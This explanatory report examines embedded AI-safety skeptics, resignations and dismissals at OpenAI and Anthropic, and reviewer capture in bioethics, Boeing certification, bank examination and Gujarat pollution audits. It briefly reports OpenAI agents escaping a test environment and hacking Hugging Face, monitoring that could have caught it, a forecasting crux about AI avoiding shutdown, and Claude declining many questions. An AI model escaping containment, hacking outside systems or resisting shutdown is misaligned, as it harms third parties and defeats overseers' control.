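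One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics more than another argument would, and years without one would reassure the worried group. But even resolving this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a shift by a trusted peer would suggest important new information had emerged.

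AI has since progressed faster than either side of the original tournament expected. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondhand summary, describes a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given the benchmark results that occurred a 9.7 percent chance.

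This counts against the skeptics' judgment about timing, since most of them came from that pool of superforecasters. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because both groups already thought very capable AI was likely by 2100, and progress on many capabilities did not prove to be a strong crux. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, most of the project's questions will not resolve until 2030. Even then, accurate forecasts about AI in 2030 would not guarantee accurate forecasts about 2100.

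### Sharper claims, few conversions

People who have taken part in adversarial collaborations generally like them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 participants from 13 projects, and 27 said they would do it again, though nine of them were hesitant. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent. All the respondents came from projects that were published or close to publication, so the worst experiences are probably missing. Philip Tetlock also helped to run the AI risk project and has long studied forecasting, so he is not a detached judge of the method.

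The arbiters, who were best placed to see what the method changed, could see the choices each team would have made alone and thought these would often have led to confident, contradictory results. Working with an opponent, the researchers designed their studies more carefully and drew more modest conclusions. That is a real change in outcome in science, where other people use the published claim, but a company's more accurate claim about a product helps users only if it changes what the company builds or releases.

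A decision may change without anyone changing their mind about the underlying question, though, because people who disagree widely about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do about it. One of the skeptics in the AI risk project argued that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 percent chance.

### Using the method inside a company

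OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to trying adversarial collaboration in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both relaxed some safeguards to allow the tests and published their findings in August. Anthropic's testers found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but thought OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most respects. OpenAI's testers found that Claude avoided many factual errors by declining to answer, up to 70 percent of the time in some tests.

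As competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to look for faults in each other's models, and neither company's testers depended on the other for their salaries. But the companies did not agree on a shared test, appoint an arbiter or say what result would count as a failure. The models were also already on sale, so the findings could influence later models but not the decision to release these.

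In 2026, Anthropic researchers discussed unpublished work with Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two developers of the global workspace theory of consciousness. The researchers had found a set of internal representations in Claude that resembled the workspace the theory describes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that Anthropic's report was still changing during these discussions, partly in response to their questions. The first draft of their paper objected that Anthropic had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing switch that the theory requires, and that a capacity of about 25 concepts seemed too high. Anthropic added analyses that found such a switch when Claude received ambiguous evidence, and suggested that the 25 concepts amounted to about six distinct ideas.

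Dehaene and Naccache italicized their comments on the later findings, so readers can see what they asked for and what they got. This provides an unusually clear record of outside influence. But they were hardly opponents, since the findings supported their own theory, and no product depended on the answer.

A development team could use this method to settle a dispute about a release. In the example from the beginning of this report, a program sorts patients' messages by urgency. The ethicist expects it to miss more urgent messages from people writing in a second language, and the lead engineer doubts it. They could agree to test 500 urgent messages from second-language writers and 500 from people writing in their first language, and to delay the launch if the miss rate is at least five percentage points higher for second-language writers. Someone outside the product team would choose the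 messages and keep them from the engineers until the program was final. The manager who controls the launch would also have to sign the agreement, because otherwise the product could still launch on Friday even if the engineer conceded the point.

Such a test would not help if the ethicist thought that a clinic should not use software to sort these messages at all, because measuring an error rate cannot settle a disagreement about what a clinic owes its patients.

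Control of the schedule is another problem. In a scientific dispute, a delay usually means that neither side gets a publication. In a company, the launch may go ahead by default if the test is late, so the team that owns the system can get its way by being slow to provide access or data. The agreement would need to make the launch wait for the result. It would also need to set a deadline for the ethicist, who could otherwise block the product by never finishing the test.

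## Safety researchers who left or were dismissed by AI companies

Skeptics inside a company can influence a launch only while they work there. OpenAI has closed several safety teams since 2024 and lost many of their members. At the start of October 2026, it was in a public dispute with three safety researchers it had just dismissed. Other AI companies have lost safety researchers too, but OpenAI's departures are the best documented.

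### The Superalignment team and its successors

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that July. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, so the promise mattered about as much as the number of staff. But the amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

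The team lasted ten months. Sutskever had been on the board that removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Leike, however, wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

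Later teams at OpenAI did not last long either. The company closed AGI Readiness, which studied how well OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI, when its leader Miles Brundage left in October 2024. Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks, lost two heads in less than a year, and a spokesperson said the company had distributed the work across several teams. Microsoft and Facebook had explained their own closures similarly. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of about seven people. But it hired a new head of preparedness around the same time, so counting only the closures overstates the decline.

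In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only asked outside researchers to comment on a safety document after removing anything sensitive. In early 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

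### What a count of departures can show

By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). The figure probably comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring. He recalled that about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained, though his estimate depends on whom he counted. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it.

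Suppose a team of 30 loses 14 people in six months. If a share r of the company's staff leaves in an ordinary year, one would expect the team to lose 30 × r × 0.5 people in that time anyway. The turnover and hiring figures below are hypothetical.

| Ordinary turnover per year | Expected departures in six months | Departures beyond that | New hires | Team size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
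| 20% | 3 | 11 | 20 | 36 |
| 60% | 9 | 5 | 14 | 30 |

Fourteen people leave in every row, but the team shrinks by almost half in one case and grows in another. Ordinary turnover would have to be 14 / (30 × 0.5), or about 93 percent a year, to explain all 14 departures from a team of 30 in six months. Losing half a team in a few months is therefore probably unusual even at a company where people change jobs often. Smaller counts are much less informative. Annual turnover of 20 percent would produce three departures from the same team in six months, even if all three people were worried about safety.

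Headcount also doesn't measure experience. A new hire who replaces a departing researcher restores the count immediately, but may need a year to learn which engineers will listen to bad news.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine its internal records of the incident. About a month after they published their findings, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the hack.

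*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) report what each of the fired employees posted about the reasons for the firings.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put the reason in writing |
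| Mikita Balesni | Investigating the hack, and working with other companies to keep AI models possible to monitor | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked |

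On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. They also denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to a news site. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter described Balesni as careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

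OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company as saying the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no examples.

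Later that month, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

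Neither side disputes that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, or that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at about the same time. Both sides say they want outside assessors and models that people can monitor. They disagree about whether the researchers told outsiders anything confidential, and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard for his dismissal, but OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR when it spoke to Forlini.

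The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. A company can reasonably be suspicious because nobody can check what they contained, but many Signal users delete messages routinely. The researchers, for their part, cannot use the missing messages to clear themselves. Greenblatt also worked for one of the two organisations that OpenAI had allowed to see its records. If he was entitled to some information through official channels, a private chat might have broken procedural rules without revealing any secrets to him.

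Koch and two co-authors argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. Alex Turner, one of the co-authors, used to work at Google DeepMind, and Koch and the other co-author help AI whistleblowers. Their argument depends on the researchers' account, since a company can invite auditors in and still reasonably forbid staff to brief them privately. They also report Wang's explanation that she opened the email by accident and told the company within minutes. If that is right, and OpenAI had no other complaint against her, dismissal seems harsh.

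As with Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google, outsiders would need to know how the company treated other people who broke the same rules. They would also need to see the investigation's findings and the written instructions about what Korbak could tell METR.

### Whether the remaining staff became afraid

The three researchers wrote that talk about their dismissals was making current employees "afraid to speak". Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The fear is plausible, particularly if Korbak is right that he received no details, because employees who have to guess which rule a colleague broke may avoid outsiders altogether.

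The researchers are not neutral witnesses, and they had already left the companies. They may have heard from friends who still worked there, but those friends might be unusually worried. Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of AGI two years earlier, so some of the reluctance could predate the dismissals.

There is a little evidence that people kept talking. Forlini describes a continuing debate inside the company, and a research leader sent staff a memo strongly agreeing with the three researchers' recommendations. The memo shows what management wanted employees to believe about speaking up, but not whether they believed it. Employees also risk less by arguing about why colleagues lost their jobs than by arguing for a product to be delayed.

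An anonymous staff survey would be more informative, especially if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October. The company could also compare how many safety concerns staff reported in the months before and after. A drop would be ambiguous, because staff may report fewer concerns when they are afraid or when they have fewer to report.

### Departures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which hired several of the people who left OpenAI in 2024, has also lost safety researchers. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, later left because he thought AI development was moving faster than work on safety and transparency, according to *Former Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Race Could Become 'Uncontrollable'* (Lawson,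 2026).

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 attracted the most attention. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. In October he testified before the New York City Council. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) also names Turner and Kokotajlo among the expected witnesses.

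Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He was therefore not an embedded skeptic in the usual sense, and his warning was probably more striking because raising concerns was not his job. When he left, Anthropic lost someone who helped build its models rather than a critic like Benton.

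None of these people accused Anthropic of dismissing them for raising concerns, an important difference from the dispute at OpenAI. But a researcher who resigns after failing to change anything no longer takes part in the company's internal discussions, just like one who is fired.

### Staying to influence or leaving to speak

The case for staying is that an insider sees problems early and can sometimes get them fixed, while a researcher who leaves may be replaced by someone less worried. Balesni says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board to broker a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible, and an outsider would have struggled to get those meetings. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and over a thousand employees of AI companies later used it in an open letter in July 2026.

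Staying weakens a critic's independence. Researchers at these companies often own shares that could make them rich, and they may keep finding reasons to stay for one more launch. Their presence also helps the company look careful. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, represented the company at the New York hearing. He may have been the best person to answer technical questions, but he was there to speak for the company as well as about the risks.

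People who leave can speak more freely, and more convincingly if they give something up. When Kokotajlo resigned, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Brundage left partly to publish without the company's restrictions and with less bias. But former employees still have to keep trade secrets, their knowledge goes out of date, and a resignation can attract wide attention only once.

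Departures may also weaken debate inside the company. If the most worried researchers resign, their former team may agree more easily on a false conclusion, as like-minded groups did in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' hiring experiment.

Leike took a middle course by moving to a competitor that he thought took safety more seriously. This kept him close to the development of advanced models, but it gave a rival company a talented researcher and may have intensified the race. Another option is to criticise the company publicly while still working there, as the two Anthropic employees did. Such critics have an insider's knowledge and get some of the publicity of a resignation, but they can do this only as long as their employer tolerates it.

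The choice between staying and resigning depends mainly on whether the company is acting on the researcher's advice and whether the public would learn anything new from a resignation. A researcher who is about to get a dangerous test environment fixed should probably stay at least until that happens. A researcher whose warnings executives have rejected for a year has much less to lose by leaving, particularly if someone equally worried can take over the job.

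### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report concerns, if their work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

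The employee can report the concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and report to their directors every quarter. The quarterly reports would give OpenAI's board some evidence of whether staff have stopped raising concerns.

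Under SB 53, an employee who sues must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Placing this burden on the company helps employees in cases like the one at OpenAI, where the company holds most of the records.

But the list of recipients does not include outside research groups or newspapers. If Korbak and Balesni only talked to METR or Greenblatt, this part of SB 53 would probably not protect them. They would have a better case if they had also raised serious dangers with managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissals. A general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

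A bill before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. Constantin reports that in late October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns.

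If an embedded skeptic sues and wins, a court can award money or perhaps reinstatement, but by then the company will have released the model the skeptic was worried about.

### Whether exits changed the companies

The clearest change after a departure was in how OpenAI treated people who left. In May 2024 reporters revealed that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had helped expose this. Within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreements. The threat had been in its paperwork for years, so the publicity very likely prompted the change.

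It is harder to find a similar change in how OpenAI built AI. Its leaders responded to the 2024 resignations with public assurances (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024), and the board set up a safety and security committee later that month. The board may have been responding to the resignations, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model. The company still closed its AGI Readiness team that autumn.

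Coxon had a quicker effect on politics. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his posts with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and introduced it that month, though it has not become law. Four days after the posts, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. But the Hugging Face hack had already alarmed politicians and AI staff, and NPR reported that it contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. The hack might well have led to the same promise a few weeks later without him.

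The biggest missed opportunity may have been a warning from two OpenAI employees who had not left. Months before the hack, they told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. In late October, OpenAI reported that when it ran its new monitors on records of the hack, they raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. Monitors built earlier might have done worse, because it is easier to build something to catch an attack when engineers know how it happened. Still, the replay suggests that OpenAI would have had a good chance of stopping the hack if executives had taken the employees' advice.

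## Capture of in-house and on-site reviewers in medicine, aviation and banking

The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed became public critics of the company. A captured reviewer attracts much less attention because they stay in the job and keep signing reports while coming to see things much as the company does. To outsiders, this can look the same as honest agreement. Drug companies, aircraft makers and banks have worked with in-house or on-site reviewers for decades, and their experience shows several ways capture happens. The best measurements come from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists tested whether pollution auditors would report more honestly if factories no longer chose and paid them.

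### Bioethicists on company payrolls

Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, set up an ethics advisory board in 1998. That year, scientists it had funded announced they had isolated human embryonic stem cells, a process that destroys the embryo. The board's five members, led by the theologian Karen Lebacqz, concluded that the research was acceptable under conditions such as informed consent from the embryo donors and concern for global justice. They published their reasoning in a bioethics journal in 1999.

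Other ethicists could criticise the board's published argument, but they could not tell from it whether the board would ever have told Geron to stop. The research was well under way before the board gave its opinion. Bioethicists also disagreed deeply about embryos, so a company could easily find five who already thought the work defensible and whose judgement would not have to drift for them to approve it.

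Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, thought paid ethics advice was almost impossible to check. Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist, had compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who also take companies' money but need a reputation for integrity. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, Elliott (2001) replied that another accountant can discover that a company has falsified its books, whereas ethicists start from different theories and may change their minds at any time. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a consultant changed position because of an argument or a fee.

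Money can also influence ethicists who haven't been hired to give an opinion. The drug company Eli Lilly stopped its annual gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, after the center's journal published articles critical of how doctors prescribed Prozac. The gift hadn't stopped the editors from publishing the articles, but the next editor would know that similar criticism could cost the center funding. Elliott also cites Laurie Zoloth, a member of Geron's board, who thought honour and status were a greater temptation in corporate work than money.

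Elliott had seen something similar on a psychiatric hospital's research ethics committee, which had the power to reject studies. He objected to trials that gave severely ill patients a placebo when effective drugs existed. Many committee members ran such trials for drug companies, and others worked under senior psychiatrists who did. The committee kept approving many of the trials, and the hospital eventually dissolved it and appointed new members. This is one side's account of a heated dispute, but it shows why a veto may achieve little if most of the people who hold it benefit from approving studies.

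In 2002 a task force from two American professional associations defended paid consulting by bioethicists, under conditions meant to protect their independence. According to *Not so public relations* (2003), a critical account, the task force wanted companies to seek out paid bioethicists because ethicists could influence corporate research only by taking part in the discussion. McLennan and colleagues later made a similar case for embedding ethicists in AI teams. The task force included Zoloth and others who had advised companies, and who therefore had both first-hand knowledge of the work and an interest in defending it.

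Elliott (2005), in *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?*, did not think disclosure would solve the problem. According to BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?*, he pointed to research showing that doctors who accept gifts from a drug company prescribe more of its products, even when they believe the gifts have not influenced them. If ethicists are similar, their sincere statements that the money made no difference are weak evidence that it didn't.

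### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its safety certification. A Boeing engineer in this role decides on the FAA's behalf whether part of a design meets the rules. Most company ethicists have no such authority, but Boeing pays the engineer's salary, and the engineer's colleagues may need an approval to stay on schedule. In 2005 the FAA reorganised the system and gave manufacturers more authority over this work.

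The FAA knew of problems with the arrangement before Boeing's 737 MAX entered service. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing by 2015. The investigations found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented the company's interests instead. Boeing paid $12 million in a settlement and agreed that the two most senior people in its certification unit would not advocate for the company.

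In a November 2016 survey of Boeing staff, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the later inquiry. The FAA certified the 737 MAX four months after the survey. The survey is good evidence of pressure but a poor measure of capture, because certifiers who had fully adopted the company's view might not have felt pressured.

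Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. House investigators found that Boeing's certifiers, who were supposed to represent the FAA, had noticed some of the important problems during development and raised them inside the company, but had not kept the FAA adequately informed. Business Jet Traveler mentions a certifier who raised concerns in 2016 that did not lead to adequate design changes.

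The FAA may have been captured too. In a survey of its aircraft certification staff, 54 percent said the agency did not delegate work appropriately, and 56 percent said outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. FAA engineers might therefore not have stopped the design even if they had done all the certification themselves. After the crashes, the FAA also investigated possible undue pressure on Boeing's certifiers and sent the company letters about it in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

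Congress passed a reform law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more control over the certifiers and required an expert panel to review the system. Boeing also reorganised its certification unit. The panel's 2024 report, which the FAA published, drew on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. It found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still punish certifiers through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024).

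Some Boeing employees told the FAA-appointed panel they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing said it strictly prohibited retaliation. A missed raise can have other causes, but certifiers who believe an objection will cost them money may object less, even if that belief is wrong. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

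In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a job the agency had taken back after the crashes and later production problems. Boeing and the FAA were to issue them in alternate weeks, which could provide a useful test of capture. If FAA inspectors kept finding more faults than Boeing's did in aircraft from the same production line, the most likely explanation would be that Boeing's inspectors were more lenient or less thorough.

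### Examiners inside large banks

Bank examiners do not work for the banks they review, so they avoid the most obvious problem at Boeing. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US regulator, station teams of examiners at the largest banks to read internal documents, meet managers and follow risks throughout the year. If having a separate employer were enough to prevent capture, these examiners should have been fairly safe.

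After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the head of the New York Federal Reserve, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim reported in 2009 that the supervisors deferred too much to banks and were often afraid to contradict their own superiors. One employee told him they could see the capture within three weeks of starting the job. Examiners relied on the banks for information and wanted to keep relations friendly. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they were disruptive.

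His report relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when everyone had reason to assign blame. Examiners may also have missed the danger because they shared the mistaken beliefs of most economists and investors at the time. Still, the New York Fed had commissioned the report and had nothing obvious to gain from an unflattering answer.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She said her superiors pressed her to change that finding and that she refused. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

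Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one excerpt, a senior Fed official described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as legal but shady. After examiners questioned Goldman about the deal, a colleague worried that criticism would discourage the bank from telling them about such deals in future. The worry was reasonable, but examiners who always act on it will never use what they learn against the bank.

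The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra solely for her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the guidance she had relied on was not a law or regulation covered by the whistleblower statute, so the court never decided why she lost her job. The recordings are better evidence of how examiners talked to and about a bank than of why she was dismissed. Journalists chose the excerpts, and examiners may have been less deferential in the rest of the recordings.

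Regulators already had rules to keep examiners from becoming too close to a bank. They commonly move the leaders of examination teams to another bank after about five years. Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner with main responsibility for a bank cannot take a paid job there for a year after leaving the regulator. The Fed extended this restriction to more of its senior supervisors in 2016. But by the employee's account, capture took three weeks, so a five-year rotation would come too late to prevent it.

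### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to commission an annual environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but the required sampling and laboratory tests cost considerably more at most plants, so many auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

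Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
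| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Second checks | None that auditors expected | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones |

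Near the end of the trial, engineers also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants in the old system, and the researchers compared the engineers' readings with the auditors'. This gave the researchers an independent measurement of what the auditors should have reported, which almost every account of capture lacks.

The old system was badly corrupted. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit and 7 percent over it. The back-checks found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors reported readings as legal 28.8 percentage points more often than the back-checks did.

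Under the new system, that gap fell to 5.4 points. The estimated effect was therefore

5.4 − 28.8 = −23.4 percentage points,

a reduction in false reports of 23.4 / 28.8, or about 81 percent. Some auditors still lied. They placed 39 percent of plants just below the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. Differences in honesty or training between firms can't easily explain this. The firms could measure accurately but apparently chose not to at plants whose owners decided whether to hire them again.

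The result also counts against Donaldson's hope that reputation keeps paid reviewers honest. In the old market, auditors could win business with a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but any such premium was not enough to make the system reliable.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, gives this as a 28 percent reduction in emissions. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

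The most polluting plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants probably cut the most because they had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have helped because the regulator had the power to act on them and did.

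The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings, though they had evidence that those readings were real. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, so even an honest auditor could not report on every plant. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

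Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, with too few plants to test each one separately, so the trial cannot show how much any one achieved. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else might have changed at the same time. The changes probably depended on one another. A central fund might achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and without back-checks an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

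Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose the pairings. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit. The state's guidelines also require double-checks of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the audit fee to later guidelines. If those guidelines let companies negotiate the fee, auditors might again compete on price by measuring less.

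### Which safeguards have evidence

The best-supported reform is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own reviewers, though the evidence supports it only as part of the Gujarat package. Paying reviewers from a central fund differs from giving them a separate employer. The New York Fed's examiners had a separate employer and still seem to have deferred to banks because they needed the banks' information and goodwill. The Gujarat auditors visited a plant for about three days a year, so the trial provides little evidence about reviewers who spend every day with the people they are judging. The independence of AI evaluators similarly depends on the terms of their access as well as on who funds them.

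Experiments also support second checks as part of the package, and banking provides some further evidence. Under American law, federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Because both examined the same banks, differences between the banks cannot explain the gap. Alternating examiners revealed the state regulators' leniency but did not necessarily correct it.

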